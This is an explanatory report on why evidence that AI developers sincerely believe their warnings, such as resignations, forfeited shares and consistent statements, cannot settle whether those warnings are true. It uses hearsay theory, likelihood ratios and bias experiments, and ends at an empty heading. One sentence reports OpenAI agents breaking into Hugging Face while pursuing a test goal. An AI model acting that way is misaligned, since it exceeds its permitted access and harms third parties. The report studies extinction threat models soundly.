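# Why tests of an AI developer's sincerity cannot establish whether its danger claims are true

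## Danger claims, sincerity tests and the question they leave open

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often warn the public that the technology they sell is dangerous. In this report, a danger claim is a developer's statement that its system, or AI in general, can or will cause serious harm. Developers profit from AI and may also profit from seeming to own something powerful, so much of the public argument about danger claims is over whether developers believe them. Whether the claims are true is a separate question, and good evidence that a developer believes them may do little to answer it.

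The two questions came up together in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported his posts on the social platform X, where he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence,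 a system far more capable than humans. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

Coxon's case was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, not fake. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger had qualified his remarks.

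The posts drew more views than any earlier warning of the kind. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted more than 150 million within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and the Pentagon rejected the warning, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Lichtenberg cautions against reading too much into the numbers, citing what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true and false claims alike, so the size of the audience is no evidence for Coxon's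 claim.

The argument that followed was largely about whether these people meant it. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, says he saw the warnings explained as a campaign for regulation, self-promotion or an attempt to lift share prices. Some people told themselves that nobody could really hold the belief, since anyone who did would be attacking data centres rather than posting online. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says others went through Coxon's account metadata and personal life.

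Part of the reason is the wording. Read literally, Coxon's most famous sentence is about what AI researchers believe, and Hubinger confirmed it with "we really do earnestly believe." Hubinger made a claim of his own about the danger only when he gave the figure of 10%. A smaller group of critics asked for evidence rather than addressing belief. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wanted proof of specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who noted that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company.

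### Sincerity, accuracy and three kinds of danger claim

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the distinction between sincerity and accuracy its standard form in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He described both as virtues of people. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes, and accuracy is the disposition to take the trouble that true belief requires. Applied to a single statement, sincerity means that the speaker believes what they say, and accuracy means that what they say or believe is true.

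Someone who wants to know whether Hubinger is sincere will study his earlier writing, what he tells friends and what he does with his money. Finding out whether he is right about the danger requires studying AI systems, and his state of mind then matters only as a sign of evidence he may have seen.

Danger claims also differ in their subject. Some concern what a model can do, such as find and exploit a security flaw. Others concern the resulting harm in the world, which also depends on defences, on attackers and on how widely the developer releases the model. Still others are forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet. Coxon touched on all three on CNN, in remarks reproduced in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said present models can perhaps hack into something, which might do a lot of damage to infrastructure. He also said extinction is not a risk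 "right now", because the models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger also distinguished present models from future ones. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he fears a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

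The 10% is therefore a forecast, and evidence about present models bears on it only indirectly. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. The break-in is strong evidence of what models can do, but predicting extinction from it requires further premises about how fast AI will improve and whether people will keep control of it. Informed people disagree about those premises. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* grants that many in Silicon Valley are sincere but calls their percentages guesswork.

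### The usual sincerity tests

A sincerity test is any check on whether a developer believes its own warning. Five such tests recur in the arguments about Coxon and the companies.

- Costs borne: a speaker who gives up money or position over a warning probably believes it, and Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.
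- Private statements: a speaker who voices the same fear among colleagues, with no public to impress, is unlikely to be performing, and Coxon says that executives voice more fear in private than they do to the press.
- Departures: people who quit over safety show by leaving that the worry is real to them, and Lichtenberg's list runs from Geoffrey Hinton at Google in 2023 through Leike and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI in 2024 to Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic in February 2026.
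- Consistency across audiences: a believer should tell everyone roughly the same thing, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and left that threat out when he addressed Congress in 2023, a contrast drawn in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*.
- Whether proposed rules bind the proposer: a firm that fears its own technology should accept limits on itself, and in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause only on condition that no competitor exploit it to get ahead, a condition that few expect anyone to meet soon, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

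These tests are imperfect even as measures of belief. Mills reports that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, and Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at advocacy groups. Altman's silence before Congress might mean that he never believed what he wrote in 2015, or equally that he believed it and thought it would sound mad in a hearing.

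The conditional pause is even harder to interpret. A cynic would see a promise the company will never have to keep, but someone who sincerely feared the technology and trusted rivals less than colleagues would attach the same condition, because pausing could make matters worse if it let the least careful company take the lead. Anthropic has made a similar argument. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist in Mint finds the logic circular and criticizes the company for not slowing down and for recently refusing to let a British AI security agency test its latest model.

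For Coxon and Hubinger themselves, though, the evidence of sincerity is good. Goedecke's strongest point is that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger that superintelligent AI could end human life by 2008, years before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and had shares to promote. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same argument to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca. He called the story of a corporate publicity stunt demonstrably false, but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. This history shows that people held the belief without a commercial reason to, but it doesn't establish whether Yudkowsky was right in 2008.

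### Sincere or strategic, true or false

The alternative to a sincere warning is usually strategic alarm, a warning that a speaker gives because it brings some benefit, whether or not they believe it. A speaker can also believe a warning and benefit from it, and companies may well do both. A company might claim for either reason that its new model can break into well-defended corporate networks, and in each case the claim could be true or false.

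| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | Staff watched the model break into such networks in a sound test, and they say so. | Staff ran the test on networks with hardly any defences, misread the result, and report it in good faith. |
| **Strategic** | The firm publicises the ability because it wants rules that would burden smaller rivals, and the model does have it. | The firm has no such result and hints at one to impress investors before a share sale. |

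A firm can be sincere or insincere whether its danger claim is true or false, because sincerity and truth depend on different things. The model's capabilities depend on its training and the networks it encounters. The firm's announcements depend on its staff's beliefs and its own incentives, neither of which changes what the model can do.

People most easily overlook the possibility that a warning is sincere but false, and several participants in the September dispute thought they were seeing such a case. Lambert judges that Coxon is sincere and well-intentioned, but considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He does take AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously. Goedecke defends the believers' sincerity at length, but admits that the danger itself seems to him "too silly to credit".

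Hubinger's 10% estimate fits the columns awkwardly, because humanity surviving the decade would not refute it. For a probability estimate, "true" has to mean something like "about as likely as the speaker says, given the available evidence".

All four combinations are possible, but they need not be equally common. If sincere warners are right more often than schemers, learning that a warner is sincere should raise one's confidence in the warning somewhat, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much. The prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. One gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

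Suppose a friend, halfway to the airport, announces that she has left the stove on. Over the years she has really done so on 5 trips in 100, so the prior is 5%. When the stove is on, she worries about it 80% of the time. When it is off, she still worries 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of her worry is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. Out of 100 trips, then, she worries on 4 of the 5 when the stove is on and on 19 of the 95 when it is off. She is right on 4 worried trips out of 23, and the posterior is about 17%. In odds the same step is a single multiplication:

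$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{19} \times 4 = \frac{4}{19}$$

Nobody in the car doubts that she means it. Her worry has more than tripled the probability that the stove is on, but it is still most likely off. If she worried on every trip, whether or not the stove was on, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 5%.

For AI, the corresponding quantity is how much more often researchers would voice sincere alarm of this kind if the danger were real than if it were not. Nobody has measured it. Much of the disagreement about Coxon comes from different guesses at that number, though hardly anyone describes it that way.

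### Positions on what motives show

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines, The Star reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said the companies' talk of a slowdown struck him as marketing before their stock-market debuts. These criticisms concern the companies' motives, which the critics take to discredit the warnings. But Marcus's remark could be true however dangerous the technology is, and concluding that the technology is harmless because the companies are self-serving requires a further argument.

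Other commentators reason in the opposite direction, from sincerity to danger. VandeHei and Allen talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. They write that it seems reckless not to take these insiders seriously, since insiders see models that the public has not. In the same article they call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, declines to dismiss the warnings as doom-mongering because many come from people who have built frontier systems. Both arguments mix the speakers' honesty with their access and expertise, and access is the better reason. An insider who has watched an unreleased model at work knows something about it that outsiders do not, but this advantage shrinks when the subject is a superintelligence that no one has yet observed.

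Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject both inferences, although they are convinced that the danger is extreme. On the book's website they argue that executives' motives do not bear on how smart machines would behave. The danger may be real or unreal whether or not talking about it is profitable. They concede that incentives can show "a little about how much to trust the CEOs". They also appeal to motives when it suits them, citing academics and others who warn of the danger without any corporate stake. This is consistent as long as they cite these people only to answer the accusation of hype. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the danger itself as a question about the technology, namely whether anyone can create an AI that would stay friendly after it surpassed human intelligence.

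## The steps from a danger to a warning, and which of them a sincerity test checks

Nobody suspected the friend of inventing her worry about the stove, so she could be wrong only if the worry itself was mistaken. The likelihood ratio of 4 therefore came entirely from how closely her worry tracked the stove's actual state.

An AI developer's warning can go wrong at several steps. A model's abilities leave signs in test results and logs. Staff see some of those signs and form a belief about what the model can do, and the company then decides what to tell the public. Outsiders see only the announcement, so they have to infer what the company believes from what it says, and then infer what the model can do from that belief.

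A sincerity test checks only whether the company believes its own announcement. Scholars of evidence worked out much of this long ago, because courts have to decide how far to trust a witness's testimony.

### The testimonial triangle

Laurence Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, drew the steps as a triangle to help law students with the hearsay rule, under which courts generally refuse to treat a statement from outside the courtroom as proof of what it asserts. The lower left corner stands for a person's act or statement, the top for the person's belief, and the lower right for the fact in the outside world. A jury that wants to get from the statement to the fact has to infer the belief from the statement, then the fact from the belief.

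A listener who infers a speaker's belief from their words may be wrong because the words are ambiguous or the speaker is insincere. Even if the listener gets the belief right, the speaker may have misperceived the event or may misremember it. Cross-examination can expose any of these faults, so courts distrust statements by people who cannot be cross-examined.

Acts raise the same problem as words, as Tribe shows with an act that seems to carry great personal risk. In 1971, when the US government was preparing a nuclear test at Amchitka in Alaska, James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he would take his wife and daughters with him to the site. Treating the trip as evidence that the blast was reasonably safe means relying on Schlesinger's belief about its safety. He was apparently trying to calm public fears, so he might have made the trip without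 being confident. If he was confident, he may have forgotten some of the relevant data or misread it in the first place.

Schlesinger put his family near the bomb to show that it was safe, and Coxon resigned and gave up his Anthropic shares over a technology he considers deadly. Each act is fairly good evidence of what the person believed. The size of the sacrifice does not improve the data behind that belief, and if it did, we would have to credit Schlesinger's data too.

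Sincerity tests can't even fully establish what a speaker believes, because a sincere statement can still be ambiguous. Before Hubinger explained that he thought the risk from present models was low, a reader could have been certain that his 10% estimate was sincere and still been wrong about which systems he meant.

Some evidence can be used without relying on what the speaker believes. If a company publishes the logs of a break-in and outsiders can read them, they don't have to infer the break-in from the company's belief that it happened. A strict behaviourist might hope to bypass belief for testimony too, by counting how often blasts turn out safe when officials bring their families. Tribe answers in a footnote that this frequency would itself depend on how honest and observant the officials were.

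### Truthful witnesses who are wrong

David Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence*, divided the route more finely. He began with an old philosophical account of knowledge as justified true belief. On this account a witness knows that an event happened if it did happen, she got good evidence of it, and she believed that evidence. Her listeners have only her testimony, so they must check these conditions in reverse. That gives three attributes of a credible witness, each with its own question:

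- Veracity: does she believe what she is telling us?
- Objectivity: does her belief rest on the evidence, or on what she expected or wanted to find?
- Observational sensitivity: how good were her senses, and how good were the conditions in which she used them?

Schum tested the scheme by searching more than fifty legal treatises for questions that lawyers ask to attack or defend a witness's credibility. He collected 24 and found that each concerned at least one of the three attributes, and that sixteen concerned exactly one.

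A sincerity test measures veracity, which is easily confused with objectivity because people use "honest" for both. A researcher who has long expected AI to become dangerous might read an odd log entry as the start of it. She is telling the truth about what she believes, and her memory and eyesight are sound, so her fault doesn't fit neatly among those on the triangle. She lacks objectivity, because she would have reached the same conclusion from a log that showed no sign of danger.

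Courts also encounter the reverse case, a witness with an obvious interest who is telling the truth. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin give the example of a defendant's close friend, who would much prefer to say something helpful but may still be reporting what happened. They conclude that neither bias nor untruthfulness in testimony implies the other.

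Some critics of the AI companies already distinguish these attributes. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, as saying that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks commercial considerations play a large part, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily while cheaper rivals catch up. He therefore concedes veracity, but the companies' sincerity does not settle whether commercial pressure has affected what they find easy to believe, which is a question about objectivity.

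Schum also separates a witness's credibility from her competence, meaning her access to the event and her ability to understand what she saw. This distinction matters for VandeHei and Allen's appeal to insiders, who have seen models that the public has not. Schum found a similar argument in news reports and intelligence documents, where writers told readers to believe a source because he "had good access". He calls it "an open invitation to inferential miscarriage". Someone with excellent access can still lie, see what he expected to see, or misread an instrument.

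In a typical signal-detection experiment in psychology, a volunteer listens for a faint tone against background noise and says after each trial whether she heard it. Some trials contain only the noise. Her hit rate is the share of tone trials on which she reports a tone, and her false-positive rate is the share of noise-only trials on which she reports one. The noise-only trials let researchers distinguish how well she hears the tone from how readily she says yes.

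Schum points out that volunteers in these experiments have no motive to lie, so questions of veracity rarely arise. They still produce false positives, which makes this literature a place to start learning how wrong a sincere witness can be. Forecasts of extinction have no equivalent of the noise-only trial, so nobody can look up how often a given researcher comes to fear a catastrophe that isn't coming.

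### How far proof of sincerity can raise the probability

Let $b_1$ be the chance that a developer believes a danger claim if the claim is true (the hit rate of its belief), and $b_0$ the chance that it believes the claim if the claim is false (the false-positive rate). From these two rates one can calculate the most that a sincerity test could contribute. Let $w_1$ be the chance that the developer issues a warning if it believes the claim, and $w_0$ the chance that it issues one if it does not believe the claim.

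If the claim is true, a warning can come about in two ways. The developer may believe the claim and warn, which has probability $b_1 w_1$, or it may disbelieve the claim and warn regardless, which has probability $(1-b_1)w_0$. The same two routes exist if the claim is false, with $b_0$ in place of $b_1$. The likelihood ratio of the warning is therefore

$$\text{LR} = \frac{b_1 w_1 + (1-b_1)\,w_0}{b_0 w_1 + (1-b_0)\,w_0}$$

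Schum and Martin built expressions of this type for courtroom witnesses, and described their work on hearsay as an extension of the triangle. The original triangle had no numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists its inventor among the early critics of using probability theory in trials.

If $w_0$ equals $w_1$, the developer warns just as often without the belief as with it. The top and bottom of the fraction are then the same, the ratio is 1, and the warning is worthless as evidence. As $w_0$ falls, the ratio rises, provided the developer is at least somewhat more likely to believe true claims than false ones. Perfect sincerity means that the developer never warns without believing, so $w_0$ is 0 and

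$$\text{LR} = \frac{b_1 w_1}{b_0 w_1} = \frac{b_1}{b_0}$$

A sincerity test cannot push $w_0$ below zero, so $b_1/b_0$ is a ceiling on how informative a warning can be. This ceiling depends on the developer's beliefs, and learning more about its honesty cannot raise it. $w_1$ has also cancelled out, so a sincere developer that warns about only a tenth of the dangers it believes in gives warnings exactly as informative as those of one that warns about all of them.

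In an invented example of how low the ceiling can be, 200 of 1,000 danger claims are true, so the prior is 20%. The developer believes 90% of the true claims ($b_1 = 0.9$). It warns about 90% of the claims it believes ($w_1 = 0.9$) and 50% of those it doesn't ($w_0 = 0.5$). One version of this developer is easily alarmed and also believes 60% of the false claims ($b_0 = 0.6$). A more discriminating version believes 10% of them ($b_0 = 0.1$).

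| Developer | Warnings about true claims | Warnings about false claims | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms easily, sincerity unproven | 172 | 592 | 22.5% |
| Alarms easily, proven sincere | 162 | 432 | 27% |
| Discriminating, sincerity unproven | 172 | 432 | 28% |
| Discriminating, proven sincere | 162 | 72 | 69% |

Of the 200 true claims, the developer believes 180 and warns about 162 of those. It also warns about 10 of the 20 it disbelieves, for a total of 172 warnings. If it is easily alarmed, it believes 480 of the 800 false claims and warns about 432 of those. It also warns about 160 of the false claims it disbelieves, for a total of 592.

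Proof of sincerity rules out warnings that the developer doesn't believe. For the easily alarmed developer, this removes 160 false alarms but leaves 432 sincere ones, so the probability that a warning is true rises only from 22.5% to 27%. For the discriminating developer, 360 of the 432 false alarms were insincere, and removing them raises that probability by about 40 percentage points. The evidence of honesty is the same in both cases, but its effect depends on how accurate the developer's beliefs are.

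Sincerity still matters. If $w_0$ stays at 0.5, even a developer that is never wrong has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, and its warnings raise the probability from 20% to only 31%. Schum and Martin found, under an independence assumption like the one behind this formula, that a chain of inference cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link lies. A developer that judges danger well but is suspected of lying has much to gain from a sincerity test, but if a developer is easily alarmed, the weak link is its judgment, which the test doesn't check.

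Real tests don't prove sincerity, but a good one can raise the probability that a warning is true almost as far as proof would. Suppose that one in ten speakers who believe a warning would resign and forfeit valuable shares to give it, but only one in a hundred who don't believe it would. The posterior probability that such a warning is true is then 26% if the speaker alarms easily and 54% if the speaker is discriminating. If the easily alarmed speaker also gave up a house, that further evidence of sincerity could add at most one percentage point.

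The prior probability of a claim also matters because, as Schum and Martin observe, the rarer a reported event is, the more credible its source generally needs to be. If only 2% of such claims were true, a warning from a developer proven to be sincere and good at telling real dangers from false ones would have about a 16% chance of being right. A warning from a sincere but easily alarmed developer would have about a 3% chance.

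A developer's $b_0$ can vary from claim to claim. Staff who think their model can exploit a certain security flaw can check by running it again, which keeps false beliefs rare. They cannot check in this way whether a future superintelligence will kill everyone. The next section covers how honest people can come to have a high $b_0$.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the danger affects the warning only through the developer's belief, so developers who correctly believe a claim are no more likely to speak up than those who believe it mistakenly. Schum and Martin drop this assumption in their more general equations. There, a witness's chance of testifying may vary with the facts of the case, and her behaviour can provide evidence beyond that provided by the event she reports.

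This might happen with AI because a real danger is more likely to produce an incident that a company can point to, and people speak more readily when they have something to show. If believers warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio for a sincere, easily alarmed developer doubles from 1.5 to 3, and the posterior rises from 27% to 43%.

The dependence could as easily run the other way, because a real danger also brings legal liability, and a company's lawyers may insist on silence about the problems that are real. Swapping the two percentages lowers the ratio to 0.75 and the posterior to about 16%, which is below the prior. A sincere warning would then be mild evidence that the danger was not real. A sincerity test cannot distinguish these situations, since everyone who speaks in either of them believes what they say.

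The formula also treats belief as all or nothing, whereas Hubinger gave a probability. A listener learns more from knowing that he puts the chance above 10% than from knowing only that he is worried. But the same limit applies, because his figure is informative only to the extent that he would have given a different one if the evidence had been different.

### Which step the common arguments support

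Commentators who infer safety from the companies' motives, or danger from their sincerity, go directly from a view on $w_0$ to a conclusion about the world. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that arguments over motive have crowded out careful examination of the risk. Sorting the arguments by the step they support makes it easier to see what each can contribute.

The fullest recent defence of the developers' honesty is the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He disputes the charges that companies warn of danger to create hype, to angle for regulation, or to distract attention from harms such as plagiarism and water use. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". He mostly succeeds in refuting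 these claims about motives, but only some of his evidence supports the further conclusion that AI is dangerous.

Alexander's best example of early belief in the danger is Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was working outside technology, Amodei debated AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in a discussion whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee on OpenAI's safety team, he told a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate because he feared a race in which they neglected safety. He also hired a policy adviser, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body modelled on NATO. His 2026 request that the industry coordinate on slowing down repeats the hope for cooperation he expressed in 2017.

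Like Yudkowsky's early papers, this is excellent evidence of sincerity. But a belief older than a company cannot have come from that company's models. If Amodei would have stayed worried whatever Anthropic's tests found, then $b_1$ and $b_0$ are equal for those tests, and we can't infer their results from his worry today. The tests may have changed his mind in either direction, but we can't tell that from the date on a 2013 document. His original reasons may also have been good, in which case people can examine them regardless of who held them first.

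Schum adds that a witness's belief when she testifies may differ from her belief when she made the observation, so lawyers look for earlier, inconsistent statements. Such a statement may mean that she is lying or only that she has changed her mind. Altman may simply have changed his mind between 2015 and 2023, while Amodei's consistency suggests that he has believed much the same thing throughout.

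Acts that involve a large personal sacrifice lower $w_0$, since few people would give up so much to advertise a belief they didn't hold. Alexander recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already moving too fast. His statement appears in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

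All the people who made these sacrifices appear to be sincere, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google, said between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. These figures don't all describe quite the same event, but the spread is much too wide for differences of wording to explain. Their sincerity doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth.

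Companies have less reason to give warnings they don't believe if such a plot would hurt them, so Alexander's remark that the plots would be dumb is also an argument about $w_0$. thezvi makes a related point about Palisade Research's interviews with current and former AI company staff on existential risk. Most of those who talked were former staff, because the companies discourage current staff from discussing the subject. thezvi argues that a company trying to profit from fear would be unlikely to silence its most frightened employees. This argument has some force, though a company might also prefer to raise alarm through one carefully worded statement than to have several hundred employees improvise their own.

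Defenders of the companies often add that several developers, including Meta and the French firm Mistral, have said far less about extinction than Anthropic has. If such warnings helped sell software, they argue, all of these companies would issue them. This again suggests that developers who give warnings believe them. But these companies train broadly similar models and can observe broadly similar behaviour, and their leaders still hold opposite views about the danger. Something besides the test results must be shaping the beliefs of at least some of them, so the contrast that makes developers look sincere is also a reason to be less confident in their objectivity.

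**Agreement among outside experts.** Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, have begun warning the public.

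Outside experts' agreement helps a little with sincerity, because it shows that people can arrive at the fear without any shares to promote, but it mostly bears on accuracy. Each expert is a further witness with a separate hit rate and false-positive rate, and their agreement can move the probability beyond the limit of what any single developer's warning can achieve. Alexander slightly overstates the independence of his two most famous witnesses. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but this became true of Hinton only when he left Google. He also mentions in an aside that the third prizewinner, Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, which is the same kind of argument as the plot theories.

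How strongly the experts' agreement supports the claim depends on how they reached it. Suppose five sincere witnesses all alarm easily, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they formed their beliefs independently, the ratios multiply to about 7.6 and raise a prior of 20% to roughly 65%. If the same essay persuaded all five, and they would have believed it whether or not it was right, their combined testimony is no stronger than one witness's, and the posterior is 27%. The equations in Schum and Martin account for this by including only what a later witness adds to the testimony already heard. In their experiments, people judging a body of evidence as a whole tended to count agreeing witnesses twice, but stopped doing so when they assessed the details separately.

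AI researchers read the same papers and listen to the same famous colleagues, so the survey's 1,580 responses must count for far fewer than 1,580 independent judgements, though nobody knows how many fewer. The respondents also disagreed, and nearly half may have put the risk below 10%. And they were forecasting the effects of AI in general. No number of disinterested academics can confirm a company's claim that its unreleased model breaks into corporate networks if they have never used the model.

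## How honest people come to hold wrong beliefs about danger

A developer can have a high false-positive rate ($b_0$) without lying. A job can bias how someone reads evidence, a company can hire mostly people who already shared its fears, and a badly designed test can mislead the people who run it. Each of these can also lead people to believe honestly that a dangerous system is safe.

### Jobs that bend belief

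In motivated reasoning, what people want to be true or need to argue influences what they believe, usually without their noticing. It is hard to study in working life because people choose their jobs. If a company's lawyers believe it is innocent, working on the case may have persuaded them, or they may have taken the job because they already believed it. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random.

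Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers raised the chance of winning a cash prize, so debaters had a reason to report what they believed.

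At the start of the tournaments, debaters on opposing sides held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs about the facts differed by about 7 percentage points. Debaters also became about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. There was no reliable gap in how the two groups divided money between charities before the debate, and only a small one after it.

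These effects are modest. Each of the two belief gaps is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average over all three measures is about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies found. But the bias was hard to remove. The gaps were about the same size after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and a prize of 50 euros instead of 5 made no clear difference. The factual gap was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among less experienced ones, but the more experienced debaters were just as biased about the strength of their side. The bias was also known among debaters, since the adjudicators predicted it fairly well.

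Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored higher. If believing a case helps people argue it, an employer that promotes its most persuasive staff may end up promoting those who have convinced themselves and would therefore pass a sincerity test.

Expert witnesses show a similar bias when they judge how dangerous someone is. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The files came from four real cases about whether a sexual offender was likely to reoffend, and the experts scored each man on two standard risk instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores. The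 difference reached about 0.85 of a standard deviation in one case, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes that it was much larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgement. Murrie doubts that most evaluators realise this is happening, and told Pacific Standard for *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun."

A legal experiment from 1995 helps to show when the bias arises. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 people the same 27 pages of evidence from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one person took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Both privately predicted what a judge would award, then tried to negotiate a settlement. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence, and their predictions differed by about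 $18,600 on average, with the plaintiffs expecting more. The gap was about $6,900 among pairs who learned their roles after reading. Pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others.

Everyone had the same pages and ended up with the same role, so the difference must come from how people read when they already know which answer would suit them. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. In their later work, telling people about the bias did little to reduce it, but making them list the weaknesses in their own case reduced it a good deal. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the original experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found the same bias, though the standardised gap between what the two sides considered fair was only about three-fifths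 as large.

Some of this applies to people who work on AI. Like the debaters and the forensic experts, they are skilled professionals with a stake in their conclusions, so expertise alone is unlikely to protect them from bias. Many AI safety researchers have read widely about cognitive bias, but Babcock and Loewenstein give little reason to think that such reading is enough. Murrie's comparison of the two instruments also suggests that a forecast of extinction leaves more room for bias than a count of the networks a model broke into.

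The experiments don't show whether working at an AI company leads someone to overestimate or underestimate danger. In Murrie's experiment, prosecution experts saw more danger than defence experts did in the same files. AI companies also employ people with opposing incentives. A researcher whose job is to find dangerous behaviour succeeds by finding it, while an engineer with a launch date to meet would prefer that there were none.

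The size of the effect is also uncertain. A 7-point gap centred on 50% puts each side about 3.5 points from the middle, which multiplies the odds of a claim by about 1.15. If Hubinger's job had inflated his odds by that factor, correcting for it would lower his estimate from 10% to about 8.8%. But he has held his position for years, while the debaters had held theirs for 15 minutes. The effect could grow with time or shrink as evidence comes in, and these experiments were too short to show which. Still, to bring his estimate down to 1%, the bias would have to have multiplied the odds by 11, far more than any effect measured among the debaters.

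### Selection and ideology

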